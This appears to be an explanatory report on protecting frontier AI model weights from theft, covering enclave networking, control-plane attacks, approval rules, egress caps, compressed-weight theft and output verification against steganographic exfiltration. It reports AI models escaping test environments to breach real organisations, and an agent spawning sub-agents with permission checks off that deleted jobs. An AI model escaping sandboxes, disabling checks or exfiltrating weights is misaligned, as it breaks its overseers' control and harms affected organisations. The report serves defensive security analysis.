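The outer layer uses network links between sites. Outsiders may be able to touch the cable, so the air gap depends partly on encryption to stop them from reading or altering the traffic. The SL5 Standard therefore relies on a pair of encryption devices from different suppliers, each of which must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area must also run through a protected distribution system, such as a hardened conduit with alarms. The usual rules for US facilities that handle classified information require such a system only for unencrypted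 traffic, but the SL5 Standard requires it for encrypted traffic too.

Nobody can guard every metre of a cable between distant cities, though. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance connections can be secured against states, even with several approved encryption devices in series. One reason for doubt is that a state can record the encrypted traffic for years and wait for a flaw or a stolen key. Another is that it can attack the encryption devices from the outside, since they must accept data from a cable that the developer does not control. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether FIPS-validated devices are good enough for this threat, and suggest that devices certified by the US National Security Agency may be preferable if the government makes them available.

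If long-distance links turn out to be unsafe, inference is easier to keep running than training across sites. A developer can deliver a finished model to each site once and run it there for months, but sites that train a model together must keep combining their updates to it. If they exchange updates every ten seconds, they make 8,640 exchanges a day, while a courier carrying drives might make one. The drives could hold enough data, but the delay would force the developer to train in a very different way.

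Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules. They mention reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with updates exchanged once a day on physical media, which they call speculative, and ask for other ideas. Moving updates on drives also requires the developer to trust the couriers, keep the decryption keys away from the drives, and check that nobody has tampered with a drive before plugging it into an enclave.

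### The open path in the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI models under evaluation had reached external systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. These environments were not serving infrastructure, and Anthropic reported that none of its models had copied itself out. The incidents still give some reason to doubt the assumption that a developer knows every path by which data can leave.

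Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet from an environment belonging to the testing firm Irregular and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left live access in place without either company knowing. Irregular also said that the access was unintentional, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all involving the same partner and the same kind of mistake, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

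Encrypting the link would not have helped, because the connection did exactly what its settings allowed. The failure was that both companies assumed the path was closed without testing it. The first incidents happened in April, about three months before the review found them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by its first report had not noticed anything either. Anthropic concluded in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also found more misconfigurations in its internal tests that models had used, although none had led to an external compromise. Such mistakes seem fairly common.

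An open path can go unused for years if only people work on the network, since most of them have no reason to look for it. AI agents that run thousands of times and are told to get past obstacles are much more likely to find it. A developer that runs such agents near its weights should expect them to probe its network, even if no one asks them to.

OpenAI (2026) reported that its models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

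### How engineers check a link

The simplest check is a configuration review, in which engineers compare the network's settings and cabling with its design. Such a review could have found the open path in Anthropic's tests, but it could not have found an unknown flaw in correctly configured software. It also misses anything missing from the records, such as a cable that a technician added for a repair. Reviews are easier when the network blocks traffic by default. Anthropic says its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic unless someone has allowed it, so a reviewer can check a list of exceptions instead of trying to think of everything the settings should forbid.

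Engineers can also capture traffic to see where data actually goes. This can reveal a path that no diagram includes, but only if the capture equipment is placed where that traffic passes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which covers inspections under a possible AI treaty, says that network taps must intercept all or almost all communication with the accelerators to be effective. The same applies when a developer inspects its own network, because a recording made at the main gateway misses traffic through a forgotten management port. If the traffic is encrypted, the recording shows its destination, timing and volume but not its contents. A tap on a cable also can't pick up signals that travel by other means, such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions.

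The most direct way to check the isolation is to try to connect to the outside from within. A single successful connection proves that the isolation has failed, but failed attempts show only that the testers couldn't get out by the routes they tried, from the machines they used, on that day. The draft SL5 Standard builds on a NIST control that requires regular exfiltration tests, and it lets each developer decide how often to run them.

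Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked the partners that test its less restricted models to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It also wants them to have the model analyse the configuration and then try to escape. The trial should take place under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment. This tests the environment more rigorously than a fixed list of connection attempts, because the model can look for flaws that nobody has recorded.

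Evaluators can run these checks at the start of an evaluation, but a public service runs continuously while engineers add servers, change routes and install updates. Any of these changes can open a new network path, so a connection test on a serving cluster is good evidence only until the next change.

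## How are the systems that control the servers protected?

Engineers use the control plane to add servers, change routes and install updates. An intruder who takes it over can open a new path out of the cluster without having to find one that engineers forgot to close.

### The parts of a control plane

Six parts matter most for isolation. Developers use different names for them, and one product may do several of these jobs.

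| Part | What it normally does | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud identities | Decide which people and programs may change servers, storage and networks | Give themselves access to the stored weights, or lift the limit on outbound data |
| Job schedulers | Choose which programs run on which machines | Start their own program on a machine that can read the weights |
| Hypervisors | Divide a physical computer into virtual ones and keep them apart | Read decrypted weights from a virtual machine's memory, unless confidential computing prevents it |
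| Key stores | Hold decryption keys and check who may use them | Decrypt the weights elsewhere, if they also have the encrypted file |
| Build and release systems | Turn source code into finished programs, sign them and install them | Send altered software with a valid signature to every server |
| Remote management chips | Let technicians restart and repair a server that has stopped responding | Change what the server loads when it starts |

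A scheduler, which assigns work to machines, needs wide powers. Kubernetes, which NIST describes as increasingly common in AI data centres, starts programs across a whole cluster and often supplies the passwords and keys they need. Its administrators can usually see those secrets, and can start a program that reads the host machine's disk. In practice, this gives them nearly as much control as an administrator of every machine in the cluster.

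The remote management chip, or baseboard management controller, is a small computer on the server's main board that keeps running when the operating system crashes. It can change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the server boots. NIST lists known weaknesses in these chips, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give outsiders full control, and ways for an attacker to move from the chip to the server itself. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

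### How one failure spreads

Suppose the invented company installs all its software through one release system, and an intruder gains control of it. The theft could go like this:

1. The intruder adds a few lines to the loader so that it also sends out the weights it decrypts.
2. The release system compiles and signs the altered loader, then adds it to the key server's list of approved software, as it does with every update.
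3. The servers install it. Their hardware truthfully reports what they have loaded, and the key server finds that program on its list and releases the key.
4. The intruder uses the same system to install gateway software without a cap and logging software that leaves out the transfer.

Encryption, attestation, signature checks, the cap and the logs all fail in this example without malfunctioning, because they all follow instructions from the same release system. The company's two administrators might even approve the release if they see only a description of the update.

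A single setting can disable both a safeguard and the logs that would reveal its absence, even without an intruder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback, along with the logging of flagged conversations. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people, but it did not expose any weights.

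Shared dependencies also make it hard to count administrators. The invented company lists two, but a help-desk worker who can replace a lost security key could log in as either of them. The engineer who maintains the approval software could make it accept one signature instead of two. A proper count includes everyone who can change the systems that the official administrators rely on, and is likely to be much higher than the official one.

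### NIST's map of the data centre

The July 2026 draft from NIST treats AI data centres as similar to scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides the computing environment into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the data storage zone holds datasets and models. The access zone connects both to the outside and checks the identity of users and administrators. The management zone contains the tools that configure machines, schedule jobs, manage identities and monitor the whole facility.

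NIST expects the management zone to do much more monitoring than a supercomputer's, because an AI data centre has more users and exchanges more data with outsiders. The security staff's detection systems typically belong there too. This is convenient but risky, because an intruder in the zone may find the tools for changing the servers alongside those for detecting changes. Keeping a second copy of the logs that cannot be altered from the management zone would reduce this risk.

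Several of the threats in the draft directly concern administrators. An attacker may break out of a virtual machine and reach the host it runs on, or exploit the scheduling software's interfaces. Insiders may also abuse their access, and NIST counts autonomous AI agents as insiders along with employees and contractors.

The scale of these sites makes misuse harder to spot. NIST reports that hardware in the largest ones fails every day and sometimes every hour, and that this complexity makes logging and real-time detection very difficult. If an attacker restarts a server through its management chip, for example, staff may mistake the restart for another fault. Traditional audits examine a system at a single moment, but the software, models and storage keep changing. NIST concludes that AI data centre security lacks established standards and best practices.

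Its main recommendations are to log activity continuously, to verify firmware with a hardware root of trust (a fixed component that checks software before it runs), and to require a person's final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production. It also recommends zero trust, which means assuming breaches will happen and checking every request, even one from inside the network.

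Zero trust removes the assumption that everything inside the network is safe, but it depends more heavily on the identity system that decides which requests to allow. If an attacker compromises that system, the attacker's requests will pass every check. NIST's claim that zero trust prevents the theft of a model even if an attacker compromises one component is therefore too strong.

The draft gives little detail on protecting management systems. It does not specify how many people should approve a critical action, how long administrative powers should last, or how to separate the remote management network from other networks. It also leaves the supply chain, the physical site and personnel to a related project, so a developer could follow the draft closely and still have no basis for deciding which administrators to trust. NIST describes the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, which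 may be more specific.

### Requiring a second person

Two-person approval is the most direct defence against a single administrator who goes rogue or whose account is hijacked. An engineer requests one specific action, such as copying a weight file to a new cluster. The approval service checks the engineer's identity and shows the request to a second authorised person. If that person agrees, the service records both names and grants a permission that covers only this action and soon expires.

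Apart from the risk of collusion, the rule depends on the second person understanding what they approve, which is less likely if they see forty routine requests a day. The action must also match the approved request. For example, an engineer could get approval to run a maintenance script and then edit the script before running it. The service can prevent this by including a cryptographic fingerprint of the script in the request and refusing to run anything that doesn't match.

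Security depends on both how many approvals are required and how many people are allowed to give them. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of controlling each administrator's account, independently of the others. If *n* administrators can approve, the attacker controls at least two of their accounts with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

| People with authority | Chance the attacker controls at least one | Chance the attacker controls at least two |
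|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 50 | 39 percent | 8.9 percent |

A company with fifty authorised people and a two-person rule is therefore about as exposed as a company with ten and no rule. The real risk of an attacker compromising two accounts is probably higher, because one phishing campaign or bad update can compromise several laptops at once.

Finally, the approval service must itself be secure, so it should not run in the cloud account it guards. Many companies also keep an emergency account that works when the approval service is down. They need it because a fault in the service could otherwise lock everyone out during a crisis, but it bypasses the approval rule. Storing its credentials in two sealed parts, held by different people, restores some of the protection.

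### Limiting when, where and with what

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's disclosures, lists Anthropic's weight-security controls, which include versions of the other common protections. One is hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities. An administrator proves their identity, receives temporary privileges, and must prove it again after an hour. Someone who steals the temporary credential can use it only until it expires.

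In a one-hour session, an intruder could still copy out a terabyte of weights, which takes about 13 minutes over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second. They could also create another account or schedule a job to run the following night. Short sessions therefore depend on the assumption that nobody can do lasting damage before the session ends. The company can support this assumption by requiring separate approval for new accounts and raising an alarm whenever one appears.

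Device and location rules make a stolen password nearly useless by itself. The device rule accepts commands only from approved laptops, each identified by a secret key in a security chip that a thief cannot easily copy to another machine. The location rule rejects administrative commands from outside a set of named networks.

These controls offer much less protection if the attacker is already on the approved laptop. Malware there can wait until the administrator logs in, then send its own commands from the approved device and network. The controls therefore assume that administrators' laptops are free of malware. This makes the tool that installs software on those laptops part of the control plane, because whoever controls it can put malware on all of them in an afternoon.

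The servers run only programs with a valid digital signature, which the build system attaches to each finished program. An intruder on a server therefore can't simply install their own tools, though they may still exploit a flaw in an approved program. Because a signature only identifies the system that released a program, the servers would also run a harmful program if the build system had signed it.

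The company must therefore keep the signing key safe and trust everything that goes into the build, including code written by outsiders. NIST reports that in December 2022 attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, through a malicious package it depended on. A build system that had pulled in that package could have signed the result without any warning. Old versions are also a risk because a program with a known flaw keeps its valid signature until someone revokes it.

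Code review is supposed to catch malicious changes before the build, and AI models now do some of it. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic merges into its production systems. Anthropic also describes automated reviews by another Claude model, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers that people no longer do most reviews. If so, two similar models may both miss the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers. A person should probably still review changes to the key policy or the approval service.

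### Locking out the cloud provider's staff

A developer that rents its servers has to consider the provider's administrators as well as its own. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that nobody can log in to the host machines of its Nitro System or read the memory of the virtual machines on them, and that its staff cannot read customers' encrypted disks. To maintain a server, even the most privileged employee must use a limited set of administrative commands. Each command requires authorisation and is logged, and none returns customer data.

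Under an ordinary access rule, the login exists and the company decides who may use it, so an attacker can steal an authorised person's credentials. AWS says Nitro's designers left out the login altogether, which leaves no such credentials to steal. Someone who could install new Nitro software might still add a login. If AWS is right, security therefore depends on the smaller group that writes and releases the platform's software rather than on the many employees who maintain servers.

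AWS paid the security consultancy NCC Group to review the architecture of its Nitro System, starting in the last quarter of 2022 (Redford, 2023, *AWS Nitro System API & Security Claims*). The review focused on specific AWS claims about the administrative commands. The assessors considered whether the design gave an employee any way to log in to a host, and whether any command could reach customer content. AWS quotes their conclusion that "as a matter of design" they found no gaps that would compromise its claims.

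The architecture review is useful evidence because specialists looked for a hidden login, which would be a serious flaw. But such a review examines a design at one point in time, so it gives much less reason to believe that every machine in service matches the design or that later updates preserved it. NCC Group's *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (2023), the Spanish edition of the report, includes the standard warning that hiring the firm does not guarantee a system's security.

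NCC Group also examined AWS's claims about its managed Kubernetes service, in which AWS runs the scheduler's control machines for its customers. Those claims are that internal administrative commands always require authorisation and leave a record, and that the control machines run only tested software from a trusted release pipeline that no employee can bypass. Customers can also see the actions AWS staff take through their cluster's command interface, but only if they have turned on audit logs.

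Both designs restrict the provider's staff. They don't protect against an intruder who hijacks the developer's administrator account, because the provider has no reason to refuse that account's commands.

### Who held the power in two incidents

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed two incidents in which people or programs got access that nobody had decided to give them.

Anthropic learned of the first in April 2026 through a tip from an outsider. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers produce and rate training data, had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. This gave them an API key, a secret code that lets its holder send requests to models. With it they could use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web reports that the access lasted several weeks and included Mythos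 Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The contractors did not obtain weights or customer data, or enter Anthropic's core networks. An API key lets its holder query a model, but not copy files, change a key policy or start a program on a server. The separation between using a model and administering it seems to have worked.

Control over who could use the models was weaker. Anthropic was supposed to decide which contractors could use which model, but the platform held a key that gave more access than their work required. Anyone who could exploit the platform could therefore also decide who used which model. Anthropic did not detect the breach itself, but contained it quickly after an outsider reported it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report of what may be the same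 breach, in which members of a private chat group gained access with the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor.

The second incident involved an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. As ai.rud.is recounts it, an employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and these were not monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and people learned of the problem from the damage.

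Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company says its current blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or every use of AI on sensitive clusters.

The employee was the authorised person, but the power to delete jobs passed to an agent and then to agents it had started. Nobody had separately decided to give those agents unchecked access. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

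Full monitoring would have recorded the deletion, but monitoring that reviews activity afterwards could not have stopped it. If each agent had its own identity and could delete only the jobs it had started, the scheduler would have rejected the command, whether the agent had made a mistake or intended harm. Limiting permissions in the same way could also keep an agent from reading weights that its task doesn't require, as long as the agent cannot change its own permissions.

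## What protection remains if a server is already compromised?

Developers limit permissions, require second approvals and sign their software to keep intruders off the machines that hold the weights. They can rarely be sure these measures have worked, because a server with a careful intruder on it can produce the same logs as a server without one. The assumption that no internal machine is compromised is therefore among the hardest to check.

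### Why a quiet network proves little

An alarm, an odd login or an altered file is evidence of an intruder. Finding none of these doesn't prove that nobody has broken in, because an intruder may have avoided everything the monitoring looks for. State-backed intruders are good at this. IAPS reports that Chinese groups have stayed undetected inside critical US networks for months or even years.

A year without alarms should reassure a developer more if its monitoring is good at detecting intruders. Suppose the developer initially sees a 10 percent chance that a state-backed group is on its servers. If the monitoring has a 90 percent chance of exposing such a group within a year, a year without alarms lowers that estimate to about 1 percent. If the monitoring has only a 10 percent chance of exposing the group, the estimate falls only to about 9 percent. The developer usually doesn't know how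 likely its monitoring is to expose such a group, because it can test the monitoring only against attacks that its testers think of.

Even large intrusions can go unnoticed for days. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). By then the intrusion was over and the FBI knew about it (Reuters, *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies*, 2026). A foreign agency's hackers could well stay hidden on a production server for longer than OpenAI's models did in its own test.

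### What is publicly known about theft

Alper notes in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of weights are publicly known. The story is about letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, sent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in September 2026. Khanna asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for information about the companies' defences. None of the companies immediately commented. Even complete answers would cover only the attempts the companies had noticed.

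The best-known allegations come from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) say that insiders at AI companies told them between 2022 and early 2024 that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. They also told TIME that they had learned from national security officials and data centre operators about one attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre, in which the attackers stole intellectual property.

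If the first claim is true, the public count of thefts is far too low. But the insiders are anonymous, and the published text gives no model, date or method that an outsider could check. The data centre case is second-hand, and "intellectual property" could mean weights, source code or chip designs. The report also relays a former OpenAI researcher's account of two security flaws that could have let a state steal weights. One reportedly went unfixed for months after someone raised it on the company's internal chat. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the claims appeared outdated. A flaw of that kind shows only that a theft was possible.

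Harris and Harris also list publicly documented cases, including a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened customers' cloud data. None of these cases involved a frontier model's weights, but they show that capable attackers target such companies and sometimes get in. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

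Companies often disclose too little about a breach to answer this question. Fireworks, which provides AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two breaches in October 2026. In the second, attackers reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider and ran their own program there. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists the losses as internal data, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", which may or may not include weights. Some breaches stay private for much longer. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone.

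The small number of known thefts is about equally consistent with weights rarely being stolen and with victims not noticing or not reporting thefts. A developer can't use it to justify assuming that its own servers haven't been compromised.

### How long a leak takes

A developer that cannot rule out an intruder can still limit how fast the intruder takes the weights away. This is the purpose of an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time. The calculation for the invented company in its simplest form assumed that a thief could use all the outbound data. In general:

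time to leak = compressed size of the weights ÷ (outbound data per day × share usable for leaking)

If a model has 1 terabyte of weights and its service sends out 1 terabyte of replies a day, an intruder who could replace every reply with weight data could steal the model in one day. If the developer checks replies and the intruder can use only 0.5 percent of the outbound data without setting off an alarm, the intruder gets 5 gigabytes a day and the theft takes 200 days. An intruder who first compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size has to send only 62.5 gigabytes, which takes 12.5 days at the same rate.

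| Size of the stolen file | All outbound data usable | 0.5 percent usable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (no compression) | 1 day | 200 days |
| 62.5 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 1.5 hours | 12.5 days |
| 10 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 14 minutes | 2 days |

A cap has to be higher than average traffic, or the service would fail in busy hours, and an intruder may be able to fill the spare capacity. The middle term should therefore be based on the cap. If customers use 1 terabyte a day on average and the cap allows 2, the calculation should use 2. The developer can reduce the spare capacity by allowing short bursts but fixing a total for the day. It can also let a message out only in response to an incoming request, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends as a one-in-one-out policy.

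A cap works even if nobody notices the attack, and it is simple enough for a reviewer to examine thoroughly, which is rarely true of the software on an inference server.

A slower theft gives the developer more time to respond, but that time helps only if the developer notices the theft. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds. In a fast leak, the weights leave before anyone can react, for example because an attacker takes a small piece from each of 10,000 servers at once. A leak over days or weeks gives the security team a chance to notice and intervene. A leak that takes months or years may be worthless to the thief, because newer models will have replaced the stolen one by then. A developer that never notices the theft is protected only in this last case. Given how long state-backed groups have stayed hidden elsewhere, 12.5 days is a small margin.

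### The cap in the draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the hardware cap on their weight enclaves. Each developer has to set the cap based on the size of its model and its own threat model, so that a theft would be infeasible "within acceptable time scales". Two developers could follow the draft and end up with very different margins. A developer that bases the cap on the size of the weights on disk, rather than the size of the smallest useful copy, will set it much too high.

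The draft also offers several ways to keep the outputs small compared with the weights, as the cap assumes:

- Put systems that need a lot of the model's output inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary.
- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.
- Send out totals or extracts and keep the full results inside.
- Send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and let a less capable model outside the enclave write the code for it.

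These measures suit a company that uses its model for internal research. A public chatbot's product is its text, so the developer cannot send customers summaries instead of full answers. The service in the example above sends out as much data per day as its weights contain, so the measures don't suit it. It needs another control, and the obvious candidate is a way to check the replies.

Even inside the enclave, Thiergart and colleagues call for supplementing the cap with bandwidth accounting, analysis of traffic patterns, and monitoring for steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

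### Smaller copies, faster thefts

Until recently, people could mostly only guess how small a stolen model could be made. Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, commonly by a factor of two to four, but their compressed versions must run quickly and well at once, a constraint that a thief doesn't face. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, showed that a thief can take a badly damaged copy and repair it afterwards with further training, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

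Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, normally stored at 16 bits each. The original scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. A copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight scored 54.9 percent after repair. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The repair used a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01 percent of the model's original training data. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that scored no better than guessing, so the compressed copy must have preserved most of the original's knowledge.

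The evidence for larger models is mixed. A version with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 percent to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. For Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, the team found that compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals down to 0.1 bits each, or 160-fold compression, but did not fully test how well that copy worked. Their range of 16- to 100-fold compression is therefore well supported only at the lower end, and only for a very small model. If larger models compress more easily, as the team's measurements of numerical error suggest, the danger is greatest for the models that developers most want to protect.

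The paper also estimates leak times for a model of about GPT-4's assumed size, with 1.8 trillion weights that fill 3.6 terabytes. In this scenario the attacker already controls the server and reads the stolen data through accounts that pose as ordinary customers. Brown and colleagues allow for up to 200,000 such accounts, or 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and suppose that up to a tenth of each reply can carry hidden data. At these upper limits, their formula gives:

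| What an average user receives each day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
| The same, plus half an hour of voice | About 6 days | About 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus half an hour of video | Under 4 hours | About 7 minutes |

The paper's main result, that compression shortens a theft from months to days, matches the row with one image a day. The type of output matters even more than compression. Adding one image a day to text makes the theft about 50 times faster, and adding voice makes it another 20 times faster. A developer can therefore keep the language model's servers physically apart from the machines that produce pictures, speech and video, so that the servers holding the language model's weights need only enough bandwidth for text.

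Some of these inputs are little more than guesses. The estimate assumes 32-fold compression, but the small model's score had already dropped to 48.4 percent at 28-fold. It also assumes a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, however fast the thief works. At that rate, the developer would catch a four-month theft only about 11 percent of the time. At 1 percent per day, it would catch the same theft about 69 percent of the time, but a four-day theft less than 4 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that more activity by the thief might raise the risk of detection. They also acknowledge that they left out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which a defender might notice.

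Researchers have tested defences applied to the weights themselves. One was training a model to resist compression, which made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another was regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. This failed to stop an attacker who knew how to put the weights back into a standard form.

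The third defence, a forensic watermark, worked best. It hides a 128-bit label in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the team could still read the whole label after some further training. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. A watermark does not slow a theft, and the developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen copy. A state using the model in secret would not provide that copy.

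### Checking replies by running the model again

The remaining term in the formula is the share of the outbound data that a thief can use. Rinberg and colleagues, including one researcher from Anthropic, designed a way to reduce this share. Their method relies on a language model's replies being much more predictable than they look.

For each token in a reply, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The random choice is computed from a number called a seed, so with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the software should pick the same tokens again. If an intruder has altered a reply to carry hidden data, some of its tokens will differ from the ones the software would have picked.

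The system has three stages:

1. The API server logs every prompt and reply, along with the seed and the exact version of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server, isolated from the first, runs a trusted copy of the model on a random selection of these records.
3. The security team investigates if the two versions differ by more than a set threshold.

Checking a reply takes much less computing time than generating it. A model writes its reply one token at a time, but the verification server already has the whole reply and can examine every position in a single pass. On short texts, this uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. The developer can also check only a small sample. If 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least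 100. At 1 terabyte a day and 2 kilobytes a message, the larger sample is about one in 40,000 of a day's messages.

Cryptographic proofs are a less practical alternative. They could in principle show that a server ran the right model without anyone repeating the computation, but for models the size of Llama 2, producing a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

Exact repetition doesn't quite work either. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. This occasionally changes a token. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the replies, only one continuation appeared, and most of the other points had two. On their own machine, under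 controlled conditions, a Llama model with 8 billion weights had a single continuation 99.8 percent of the time.

Rounding errors can cause mismatches even on an honest server, so the verification server estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick each token with that seed, given such errors. It flags any token whose estimated probability is below a threshold. To avoid detection, an intruder can hide data only in token choices that rounding errors could also have produced.

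### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues use a game to define what it means for such a check to succeed. An attacker with one accomplice inside the inference server and another outside plays against the *warden*, the program that inspects replies.

1. The two accomplices agree on a plan.
2. A random process draws a string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and a seed.
3. The inside accomplice sees both and writes a reply of limited length.
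4. The warden examines the reply and the seed. If it flags the reply, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise, the outside accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from the reply. The attacker wins only if every bit is correct.

Random bits cannot be compressed, so their number, *n*, corresponds to the size of the weights after the attacker has compressed them. Blindly guessing all *n* bits succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest reply with probability at most α and no attacker succeeds with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε.

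The main theorem is based on counting the replies that the warden would accept. If it would accept *K* different replies to a given prompt and seed, an attacker choosing among them can convey at most log₂ *K* bits. That limit is 0 bits for one acceptable reply and 10 bits for 1,024. It holds whatever method the attacker uses, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate the method. The theorem is much less informative about false alarms. At any threshold strict enough to be useful, its upper limit on their probability is above 100 percent, so the real rate has to come from experiments.

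The limit is tighter if the outside accomplice doesn't know the seed. In the team's experiments, about 2 percent of tokens had more than one acceptable choice, usually two. At that rate, a further theorem limits the attacker to little more than 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 if it could choose tokens freely. The theorem requires a seed longer than the reply, random numbers that depend on all the tokens so far, and too little time for the attacker to search through many possible replies.

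A third theorem covers a design in which the server must get the random number for each token from a trusted system. Rinberg and colleagues present it as the strongest of their limits, but for the same 2 percent and two choices, its formula gives about 0.86 bits per token. The formula probably contains an error, and a developer should not rely on it as printed.

### What the experiments found

The team tested four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a Qwen1.5 model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, with 30 billion weights. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. They then counted how many tokens the check would have accepted at each position and used those counts to calculate the most data an attacker could have hidden there, rather than staging an attack.

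The score gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1 percent of honest tokens in the 30-billion-weight model, so the team added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's eight most likely choices before the random pick. A token that fails only the first test counts as suspicious and can carry at most 3 bits, because there are only eight options. A token that fails both tests counts as dangerous.

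For the 30-billion-weight model, the combined check left less than 0.5 percent of the outbound data usable for leaking, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the results only slightly.

The paper gives two conflicting figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check marks as dangerous. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01 percent would put a false alarm in about 5 percent of honest 500-token replies, while a rate of 1 percent would put one in more than 99 percent of them. The paper's charts show the rate in percent, so 0.01 percent is more likely the intended figure.

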